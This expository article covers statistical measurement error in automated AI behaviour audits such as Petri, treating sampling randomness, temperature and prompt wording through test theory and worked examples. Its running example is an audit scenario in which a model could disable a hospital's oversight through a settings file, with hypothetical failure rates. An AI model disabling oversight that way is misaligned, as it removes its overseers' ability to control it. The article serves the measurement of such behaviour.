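# Sampling variation and prompt sensitivity as measurement error in AI audits

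## Audit scores, repeated testing and the idea of a true score

An AI audit tests how an AI model behaves, for example whether it deceives its users, helps with a crime, or switches off a monitoring system when it gets the chance. Auditors put the model under test, the *target model*, through many situations, score what it does in each, and average the scores. These averages are mainly of interest for comparing models. In a typical comparison, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report the developer published with that model in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5, and less than Claude Mythos 5, on the company's automated audit.

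A small difference like that is hard to interpret, because the same target model can answer differently when a question is repeated or reworded. If an auditor repeats the whole audit on an unchanged model, the averages will change. Some of this change may be *measurement error*, the difference between what an instrument shows and the quantity it should show. Some may come from the behavior the audit is meant to study. If a model helps with a crime in one conversation out of ten, both the help and the refusals are part of its behavior. To separate the two sources of variation, an auditor needs to define the score the model would get without error. The usual definition comes from psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational tests, and its standard statement dates from 1968.

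### One answer's way through an audit

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a convenient example because it is widely used. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has since taken over Petri's development.

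An audit with Petri starts from a *scenario*, one test situation or question, which psychometricians would call an item. A researcher describes it in a paragraph of plain language. In one scenario from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a complex patient case. The files include a memo revealing that the administrators monitor the system's treatment recommendations and shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The system also has access to a settings file that it could use to disable this oversight, and the scenario tests whether it does.

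A second AI model, the auditor model, turns the paragraph into a conversation. It writes the administrator's messages and invents the patient files and the output of any command the target model issues. The two models exchange messages for several turns. The target model's output in one such conversation is one *sample*. A third model, the *judge*, reads the transcript and marks it from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user or self-preservation. (In other audits the judge may be a person.) Averaging the marks over all the transcripts gives the target model's score on each dimension, which Anthropic reports on a scale from 0 to 1.

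In the first published results, five auditor models each took every target model through 111 scenarios once, producing 555 transcripts per target model. Five judges scored each transcript, but the resulting 2,775 scores come from only five conversations per scenario, each with a different auditor model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 scenarios, two auditor models and three judges, for 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores, and again each auditor model ran each scenario once. According to hugobowne's summary in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic's in-house audit ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, or two per scenario. These audits cover many scenarios, but they contain little direct information about what the target model would have done if the same conversation had started over.

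### Where the variation enters

The most obvious source of measurement error is the randomness in how the target model's answers are generated. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (jmason, 2025) quotes a short account of this step from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The model then computes the next probabilities from the text that includes the chosen token, so one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

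*Temperature* is the setting that controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token $i$ the number $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model can output only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the logit for "yes" is higher by 1. At temperature 1 the model outputs "yes" 73% of the time. This falls to 62% at temperature 2 and rises to 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 100%, so by convention temperature zero means always picking the most likely token. Using temperature zero to try to remove the variation has its own problems.

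The hardware can still produce different answers to the same prompt. A company that serves a model to many customers processes their requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the servers are. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's finding that this changing load is the main reason nearly all such services give varying output, whatever kind of chip they use. Berkowitz, in *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference*, explains that the arithmetic changes with the size of the batch, so two identical prompts can produce slightly different numbers for the same token. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations matters. In double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Such differences are nearly always harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first, and the answers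 diverge from there.

Results can also depend on a scenario's *wording*, which here means one way of phrasing and formatting it that should leave its meaning unchanged. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites work in which models' moral judgements shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". It also gives an example in which GPT-4's accuracy on a puzzle about false beliefs dropped from 97.5% to 0% when an object went *on* a box instead of *in* it. That may well reveal shallow reasoning, but it changes the facts of the story, so it is a new scenario rather than a new wording. Format includes whether the model picks from a list or answers freely, and the order of any worked examples in the prompt. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that these matter even at temperature zero. In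 Petri, the auditor model writes new wording in every conversation, so when two conversations from the same scenario end differently, nobody can tell from the two transcripts alone whether the wording or random sampling was responsible.

Part of the variation in audit scores comes from the judge, which marks transcripts after the target model has finished. When Anthropic had the same judge mark the same transcripts twice, the two sets of marks typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Judges also differ from one another consistently. The OpenAI model o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and rated transcripts as less misaligned than other judges did. GPT-5 seemed to mark models from its own family (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) more leniently than the other judges did. Averaging a hundred GPT-5 marks per transcript would smooth out the random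 variation in its marks but would not reduce this leniency. The theory below deals with the random variation.

### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest and most widely used model of mental testing, writes the score that a test taker gets on a particular occasion as

$$X = T + E,$$

observed score equals *true score* plus error ($T$ no longer stands for temperature). *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that virtually all widely used fixed benchmarks take this model for granted without announcing it, since they treat a model's average over the questions as its capability and any departure from it as noise. The paper lists two assumptions that come with the equation: the error averages zero, and it does not correlate with the true score.

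In the standard version of the theory, these are more like consequences of the definitions than assumptions. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out that version in their 1968 book on mental test scores, and *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) restates their definitions. A test taker could have got various scores, each with some probability, and Lord and Novick call this distribution the *propensity distribution*. The true score $T$ is its mean, the long-run average over independent repetitions of the same measurement on the same person. The error is the difference between the observed score and the true score, $E = X - T$. It must average zero for each test taker because $T$ is the average of $X$. Since this holds whether the true score is high or low, the error cannot correlate with the true score across test takers either.

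If a target model disables the hospital's oversight in 30% of conversations, and each conversation is scored 1 if it does so and 0 if it does not, the true score by this definition is 0.3. Each conversation's score then has an error of $+0.7$ or $-0.3$, and the errors cancel on average: $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$. These errors occur even if the judge marks every transcript perfectly. The true score is the mean of the scores on this test, which may not capture the trait the auditors care about, such as a general disposition to undermine oversight. Borsboom's later criticism of true scores starts from this distinction.

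No data can contradict a definition of this kind, because any set of scores with a mean will fit it. Its content depends entirely on what counts as a repetition, which Lord and Novick had some trouble defining for human test takers.

### Mr Brown and the fresh conversation

The idea of averaging away error came from astronomy. An astronomer can measure a star's position many times without one measurement influencing another, so the mean is a sensible estimate of the position. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, explain why this fails for people. Someone who retakes a test has learned from the first attempt, is bored, or remembers their earlier answers, so the second score depends on the first. The usual notion of probability as long-run frequency requires independent trials.

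Lord and Novick explained the true score with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, brainwashes him to remove all trace of the question, then asks again, many times over. Mr Brown is undecided, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The proportion of yeses estimates the probability that he says yes, which is his true score. The brainwashing makes his answers independent. Later accounts keep this condition but describe it more mildly. *Item Response Theory* (2021) defines the true score over infinitely many administrations of a test, assuming that the test taker does not remember the questions.

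Borsboom and colleagues call this a functional thought experiment. It gives the mathematics an interpretation by having the reader think of Mr Brown's answers as if they were throws of dice, and it does not argue for or against any theory. They add that no long run of truly independent observations on the same unit exists in the real world, though dice come close enough that objecting would be pedantic.

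A language model comes about as close as dice do to allowing independent repetitions of the same test. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change when it answers a question, and each new conversation starts from those same weights with no record of earlier ones. The comparison with dice is also literal, because a random number generator picks each token. The repeated questioning that was imaginary for Mr Brown is therefore practical for a model. An auditor can ask the same question a thousand times, or ask a thousand copies at once, and so estimate the true score, which psychometricians could only infer indirectly, to any precision the auditor will pay for.

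That holds only if the conversations really are fresh, and several things can spoil it:

- *Stored answers.* To save money, a provider or the auditor's own software may keep the answer to a prompt and return it when the identical prompt comes in again. Ten samples are then one sample copied ten times, and the model looks perfectly consistent. Fixing the seed of the random number generator can have much the same effect.
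- *Memory features.* Some chat products carry notes from earlier conversations into new ones. An auditor who tests through such a product with the feature on is back with an unwashed Mr Brown.
- *Silent updates.* A provider may change the model behind an unchanged name. Samples from before and after the change then come from two different test takers. Lin names this among the common reasons why nobody can repeat a study, and recommends recording the model version, the date, the temperature and the exact prompts, and keeping the raw outputs.

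An analysis can also count too much evidence even when every conversation is fresh. The independence that Lord and Novick need holds within one test taker; *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) gives their name for it, "experimental independence". For a given model and scenario, it means that one sample's error does not help to predict the next one's. A hundred samples from each of ten scenarios are still not a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the model. All hundred samples from the hospital scenario share whatever is peculiar to that scenario, and they provide almost no evidence of how the model would act in a bank. Lin warns that treating such clustered answers as independent makes results look more certain than they are.

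### Three terms, and the question they leave open

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For an average of $n$ independent samples, it equals the standard deviation of a single sample divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 conversations with the 30% model above give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

The *reliability coefficient* is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. If the true scores of a group of models have a variance of 0.03 and the errors add another 0.01, the coefficient is $0.03/0.04$, or 0.75.

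*Linking* means converting scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. Something like this is needed to compare scores from Petri's first and second versions, because Anthropic added 70 scenarios, rewrote old ones and changed the judges.

All three depend on what counts as error, and so on what counts as a repetition. Lazarsfeld's interviewer asks Mr Brown the same question every time, presumably in the same words, but an auditor can also vary the wording. Suppose a target model disables the oversight in 10% of conversations under one wording of the hospital scenario and in 50% under another. If a repetition is a fresh sample under the first wording, the true score is 0.1, and a few hundred samples will estimate it well. If a repetition is equally likely to use either wording, the true score is 0.3, and those same samples give a precise estimate that is about 0.2 too low. The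 auditor could also vary the judge or the scenario and get another true score each time. The equation $X = T + E$ fits all of these equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them. Four views of the variation in AI audits differ on which repetitions the auditor should average over.

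## The view that variation between samples is noise to be averaged away

On the simplest of these views, a repetition is a fresh sample with the same prompt, settings and model version. The true score on a scenario is the target model's expected score under those conditions. Differences between samples are random error, which an auditor can reduce by taking as many samples as the budget allows.

Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, worked this out for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The paper defines the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the expected score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is an error that averages to zero. This is $X = T + E$ applied to each question. Official guidance has since taken the same approach. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and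 the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to run several trials per question, both to reduce uncertainty and to measure the sampling variation. The guidance mostly covers tests of what a model can do and leaves out tests of how it tends to behave, so auditors of behaviour have to borrow from it.

There is a good case for averaging across samples, because harm from a deployed model adds up over conversations. If a model disables its oversight in 12% of conversations of a certain kind, a hospital chain that has 10,000 such conversations should expect about 1,200 incidents, whichever samples the auditor saw. The hospital chain needs to know the expected rate, and a single transcript is a poor estimate of it.

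### Splitting the variance

Suppose an auditor picks a scenario at random and takes one sample from the target model. Let $A$ be the score, $p_i$ the expected score on scenario $i$, and $\mu$ the average of the $p_i$ over all scenarios. The distance between the score and the average has two parts:

$$A - \mu = (A - p_i) + (p_i - \mu).$$

Now square both sides and average. The cross term, $2(A - p_i)(p_i - \mu)$, drops out, because within any one scenario $p_i - \mu$ is a constant and $A - p_i$ averages zero. That leaves

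$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[(p_i - \mu)^2]}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[(A - p_i)^2]}_{\text{prediction variance}}.$$

The names come from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. *Data variance* is the spread between scenarios, some of which trip the model up more than others. *Prediction variance* is the spread between samples of the same scenario. Statisticians know the identity as the law of total variance, and Miller had already applied it to language models under other names. With $N$ scenarios and $K$ samples of each, the standard error of the average score is

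$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{pred}}/K}{N}}.$$

Extra samples reduce only the prediction term.

Take an audit of 100 scenarios that scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The target model fails 10 of the scenarios with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.3, and it never fails the other 70. Its expected failure rate is 12%. For a score of 0 or 1, the variance within a scenario is $p_i(1-p_i)$, so

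$$V_{\text{pred}} = \frac{10(0.6)(0.4) + 20(0.3)(0.7)}{100} = 0.066,$$

$$V_{\text{data}} = \frac{10(0.48)^2 + 20(0.18)^2 + 70(0.12)^2}{100} = 0.0396.$$

They add up to 0.1056, which is $0.12 \times 0.88$, the variance of any yes-or-no outcome with a 12% chance. One sample per scenario gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1056/100}$, or 3.2 percentage points. Ten samples per scenario reduce it to 2.1 points. More would help little, since even infinitely many samples per scenario would leave 2.0 points from the data variance.

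Miller's rule is to add samples until $V_{\text{pred}}/K$ is small compared with $V_{\text{data}}$. In Miller's example, where the expected scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. If the model answers in a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, an evaluator can get the full two-thirds reduction by reading $p_i$ directly, but this doesn't work for audits made of long conversations.

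It may be better to spend the money on new scenarios than on repeated samples. Ten samples from each of 100 scenarios take as many conversations as one sample from each of 1,000, but the standard error is 2.1 points with 100 scenarios and 1.0 with 1,000. An analyst who makes the mistake Lin warned about, and treats the clustered answers from the 100 scenarios as 1,000 independent samples, will also get 1.0, about half the correct figure.

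With one sample per scenario, an auditor can work out the total variance but cannot tell how much of it is prediction variance. Two samples are enough in principle, but a scenario's average over two samples still contains considerable sampling noise. In the example, such averages would have a variance of $0.0396 + 0.033$, almost twice the real data variance, so Wang's estimator subtracts the excess. When Wang compared two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five samples per problem, omitting this correction produced relative errors of about 70%.

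### These scenarios, or scenarios like them

Whether the data variance belongs in the standard error depends on what the auditor wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential questions similar to those.

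For the 100 scenarios, both quantities have the same estimate, 12%. Only the uncertainty differs:

| Standard error, in percentage points | 1 sample per scenario | 10 samples per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Only these 100 scenarios matter | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| The 100 stand for scenarios like them | 3.2 | 2.1 |

If only these scenarios matter, the data variance disappears from the formula and more samples can reduce the error towards zero. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{N}$, then overstates the error. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

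Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and also analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each model's capability and each question's difficulty together and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. This gives narrower error bars but requires more assumptions. It also splits the variance much as Wang does. Some of the models averaged roughly 83% on both reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but the table questions differed more from one another. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore lean towards more questions for the tables and more samples per question for the arguments, a difference that the two averages don't show.

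Which quantity an audit should report depends on whether only the tested scenarios matter. Wang's example of a test where only the fixed questions matter is a driving test with published questions. An audit might be like that if a regulator had listed particular acts that a model must never commit. Usually, though, auditors care about the hospital scenario because of what it suggests about banks and power stations, and then the larger figures apply. Even these are optimistic in one respect, because the formula assumes that the scenarios are random draws from a population, which Miller acknowledges is hypothetical. Researchers actually write scenarios to probe behaviours that worry them. The 2.1 points describe how the result might change if similar people wrote another 100 scenarios in a similar spirit, which is narrower than how the model behaves in the world.

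### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

When two models go through the same scenarios, an auditor can take the difference in score on each scenario and average the differences. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

If both models tend to fail the same scenarios, the covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise at no extra cost. This is a *paired comparison*. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that each solve about half:

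| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaging over samples | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaging over samples | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing or repeated sampling alone helps a little, and combining them helps a great deal. In the example with 100 scenarios, suppose a second model has failure probabilities of 0.5 on the 10 worst scenarios, 0.2 on the next 20 and zero on the rest, so that its failure rate is 9%. With one sample per scenario, the 3-point difference between the models has a standard error of 4.3 points unpaired and 3.5 paired. Pairing removes nearly all of the data variance, because the models fail in the same places, but the prediction variance of both models remains. Ten samples per scenario without pairing give a standard error of 2.8 points, because the data variance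 remains. Ten samples with pairing give 1.2 points, and the difference clearly exceeds the noise only in this case.

Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the prediction noise in paired comparisons is typically larger than the data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half of the standard error from sampling. Wang attributes this to language models learning from similar data by similar methods, which makes the same questions hard for them. The data also support a rule of thumb that, with one sample per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The invented example roughly fits this rule, with 3.5 points against 3.2.

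All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so behaviour audits may not follow the same pattern. Two models from different developers may well misbehave in different scenarios, and pairing would then help less. Wang also leaves out the correction for questions that come in related groups, which Miller considers important. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. An audit that includes ten variants of the hospital story has the same problem.

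Some researchers already use the paired design for behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines it with a null test, which compares two sets of samples from the same model. The true difference between them is zero, so if the procedure keeps finding a difference, the procedure is faulty.

Precise estimates can also mislead. If one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 61%, enough samples will make that one-point difference statistically significant, as Wang notes. The auditor has to decide separately how large a difference matters.

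### Ten runs of the same agent

Prediction variance is a practical problem for tests in which a model works through a long task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must repair 500 real software faults and automated tests check each repair. They tested three models, each with two *scaffolds* (the programs that let a model run commands and edit files) and at two temperatures. They ran each of these twelve configurations on the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

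A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of its ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. These figures are consistent, because ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations. The range would keep growing with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better measure of variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement at the 5% significance level, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Developers often announce gains of that size based on one run.

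The ten runs all used the same 500 tasks, so the spread between them contains no data variance. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% on one scaffold with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. As an estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of this kind, a single run has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.314 \times 0.686/500}$, or 2.1 points. Some evaluators repeat a benchmark and report the spread, but this measures only the uncertainty about performance on the benchmark's own tasks.

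One pair of attempts shows how a small difference grows. A model attempted the same task about the web framework Django twice at temperature zero. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Longer tasks leave more room for this to happen.

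### Why temperature zero is no cure

Even at temperature zero, one sample may not be an adequate substitute for averaging, because identical prompts can still lead to different answers, as the Django case shows. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

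The lab fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26. An auditor who runs an open-weight model on private hardware could accept the slowdown. A customer of a commercial service can't change these routines and may be unable to set the temperature at all. Anthropic warns developers in its *Migration guide* that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs, and that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells them to omit the setting.

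In the agent study, setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs for any of the six agents. For one agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but this could be chance, since a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. Wang shows that results for individual tasks give a far steadier estimate than the ten overall scores.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable, but it also changes what is being measured. Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller gives the example of a test with one-token true-or-false answers, where the model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, for an average of 2/3. At temperature zero, the model is always right on questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. The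 average rises to 3/4, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Lowering the temperature has turned prediction variance, which more samples can average away, into data variance, which they can't reduce. Wang found the same trade-off in real data on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, where prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

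In the 100-scenario audit, if each failure hung on one such token, temperature zero would turn the 10 scenarios with a 60% failure rate into certain failures and the 20 with a 30% rate into certain passes. The audit would report 10% instead of 12%. The data variance would go from 0.0396 to 0.09, for a standard error of 3.0 points that no number of repeats could lower. Worse, 20 scenarios would look perfectly safe although the model fails them in three conversations out of ten at its normal setting. (Taking a majority vote over many samples at the normal temperature would hide them in the same way.)

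The shift is hard to predict with longer outputs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2 hardly changed on the same scaffold, solving 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in use should sample it repeatedly at the settings its users have.

### The wording that stays fixed

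The main objection to this view is that the samples estimate the target model's failure probability under one wording of a scenario, while the calculations above treat $p_i$ as its failure probability on the scenario itself. Evaluators who ignore choices such as wording may badly understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of variation from sources such as the prompt and the judge, in which Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

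As with the two wordings of the hospital scenario, more samples only make the estimate more precise. Suppose all 100 scenarios open with the same instructions, and an equally sensible phrasing of those instructions would have produced a failure rate of 16% instead of 12%. Increasing the samples per scenario from ten to a thousand cuts the standard error for these scenarios from 0.8 percentage points to 0.08, but the estimate is still about 12%.

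## The view that wordings and formats are a sample too

The auditor in that example reports 12% rather than 16% only because somebody happened to write one set of instructions instead of the other. On a more demanding view of measurement error, an auditor who uses one of many suitable wordings has drawn a sample of one. Repeating the audit should then involve new wordings as well as new samples, and the quantity to estimate is the *universe score*, the target model's average over all admissible wordings.

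The argument for treating wordings and formats as a sample is that people apply audit results to wordings the audit didn't test. Auditors might report that a model disables its oversight in 12% of cases, without specifying a wording. Readers will apply that figure to hospitals whose administrators write memos in their own style, and a regulator would have little use for a figure that held for only one phrasing. Most auditors already accept the same reasoning for scenarios. When they use 100 scenarios to represent others like them, they count the choice of scenarios as a source of error, and the choice of wording and format is no less arbitrary.

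### Facets, universes and decision studies

This view is based on *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963. The theory splits the single error term $E$ of classical test theory into a separate term for each source of error and estimates the size of each.

In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) imagines an investigator who wants to measure how well people write. Each person writes essays on several topics, and several raters mark each essay. The people are the objects of measurement. Topics and raters are *facets*, which are sets of similar conditions under which the measurement could take place. The design is *crossed* if every person writes on every topic and every rater marks every essay. It is *nested* if, for example, each topic has its own raters. In an AI audit, the target models take the place of the people, and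 scenarios, wordings and judges are facets.

Smith starts with a trial and uses it to estimate the *variance components*, the parts of the variation that come from each source:

| Source | Variance of a single mark |
|---|---|
| People (some write better) | 0.25 |
| Topics (some are harder) | 0.06 |
| Raters (some are stricter) | 0.02 |
| Person and topic (some people do better on some topics) | 0.15 |
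| Person and rater (some raters favour some people) | 0.04 |
| Topic and rater | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

She then carries out a *decision study*, which uses these figures to predict the error of designs she has not tried. The rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions that the final average covers. With three topics and two raters, the error variance is

$$\frac{0.06}{3} + \frac{0.02}{2} + \frac{0.15}{3} + \frac{0.04}{2} + \frac{0.12}{3 \times 2} = 0.12,$$

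for a standard error of 0.35. More topics would reduce it faster than more raters, because the components that involve topics are larger. Brennan finds that going beyond three raters would gain Smith very little.

This is the error in each person's score taken by itself. If Smith only wants to rank people who all wrote on the same topics for the same raters, hard topics and strict raters affect everyone equally and cancel out, which leaves 0.09. Likewise, in an audit, a wording that raises every model's failure rate by the same amount distorts the individual scores but doesn't change the differences between models, while a wording that affects one model more than another distorts both.

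So far Smith has treated topics as a *random* facet, a sample from a larger universe of topics. She could instead declare them *fixed*, meaning that she only cares about these three. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), shows that this lowers the error variance from 0.12 to 0.05 with the same data. Most of the drop occurs because a person's particular strength on these topics now counts as part of their universe score. Smith has reduced her error by making a narrower claim. An auditor who averages over samples in one wording has likewise treated the wording as fixed, usually without noticing.

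An auditor who wants to treat wording as random needs at least two wordings. NCME uses the term "the problem of one" for data that contain only one condition of a facet, such as wording. With such data, an auditor can't estimate how much the facet matters or separate its effect from others. An auditor who tests only one wording can't tell whether another would have left the score unchanged or shifted it by ten points.

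### Messing's model of an evaluation

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapted this theory to language models in April 2026. The score for scenario $i$ in wording $v$ at temperature $h$ with model $m$, on repetition $r$, is

$$Y_{ivhmr} = \mu + \underbrace{\tau_h + \lambda_m}_{\text{fixed}} + \underbrace{\alpha_i + \rho_v + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\alpha\rho)_{iv} + (\alpha\tau)_{ih} + (\rho\lambda)_{vm} + (\rho\tau)_{vh} + \epsilon_{ivhmr}}_{\text{random}}.$$

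| Term | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | The overall average | Constant |
| $\alpha_i$ | How far scenario $i$ lies from the average | Random |
| $\rho_v$ | How far wording $v$ shifts the score in every scenario | Random |
| $\tau_h$ | The effect of temperature $h$ | Fixed |
| $\lambda_m$ | The effect of model $m$ | Fixed |
| $(\alpha\rho)_{iv}$ | The extra effect of wording $v$ in scenario $i$ | Random |
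| $(\alpha\tau)_{ih}$ | The extra effect of temperature $h$ in scenario $i$ | Random |
| $(\rho\tau)_{vh}$ | The extra effect of wording $v$ at temperature $h$ | Random |
| $(\alpha\lambda)_{im}$ | How model $m$ departs from its usual level in scenario $i$ | Random |
| $(\rho\lambda)_{vm}$ | How wording $v$ affects model $m$ in particular | Random |
| $\epsilon$ | What still varies when the request is identical | Random |

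Statisticians call this a mixed model because it contains both fixed and random terms. Scenarios and wordings are random because the auditor could have drawn others, and the target is an average over those alternatives. Temperature is a fixed term, more like the dose in a drug trial, because the auditor chooses settings such as 0, 0.7 and 1 rather than sampling them from a population. A patient who takes 10 milligrams learns little from the average effect of 10, 50 and 100. The effect of temperature also need not be proportional to the setting. Messing cites work in which nine models solved problems about equally well at every temperature from 0 to 1 and got worse only above that, so results at two settings may not predict a third. It is sensible to hold the temperature constant and report separately how far the score moves at other settings.

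For one model at one temperature, with $N$ scenarios, $V$ wordings and $K$ samples of each scenario in each wording, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_{\alpha\tau}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2 + \sigma_{\rho\tau}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\rho}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{NVK}.$$

This is Smith's rule again, with each component divided by the number of conditions it is averaged over. If the wording terms are zero, the formula reduces to the one Miller and Wang use. With data from only one model, we can't separate a wording's general effect from any effect specific to that model, so $\sigma_\rho^2$ here includes both.

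The "model" in these formulas can be either the target model or the judge. Messing analyses one at a time, and it matters a great deal which one a result is about.

Other researchers have applied generalizability theory to different objects of measurement, so variation that some treat as error is signal for others. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the guide to a software package for AI evaluation, treats the underlying task as the object and differences between models as error. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a reliability formula that treats differences between prompts as signal, and repeated queries and models as sources of error. An audit that compares target models has to treat the models as the objects of measurement, so differences between them are signal and variation due to wording is error.

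### Why more scenarios do not remove the wording effect

If the shared instructions raise the failure rate by four points in every scenario, the average will be four points too high whether it covers 100 scenarios or 10,000. This is why the formula divides $\sigma_\rho^2$ only by $V$. Adding scenarios or samples reduces the other terms but not this one.

In the audit of 100 scenarios, let the failure rates from different wordings of the instructions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and let each wording shift all scenarios equally, so that there is no interaction. Ten samples per scenario in a single wording then give a standard error of

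$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0396}{100} + \frac{0.066}{1000} + \frac{0.03^2}{1}} = 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points, where the calculation without wording gave 2.1. Spreading the same ten samples over five wordings, two in each, divides the last term by five and brings the standard error down to 2.5. Other ways to spend 1,000 conversations compare as follows:

| Scenarios × wordings × samples | Standard error ignoring wording | Standard error with wording |
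|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 10 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 100 × 5 × 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 × 10 × 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 200 × 5 × 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 × 1 × 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

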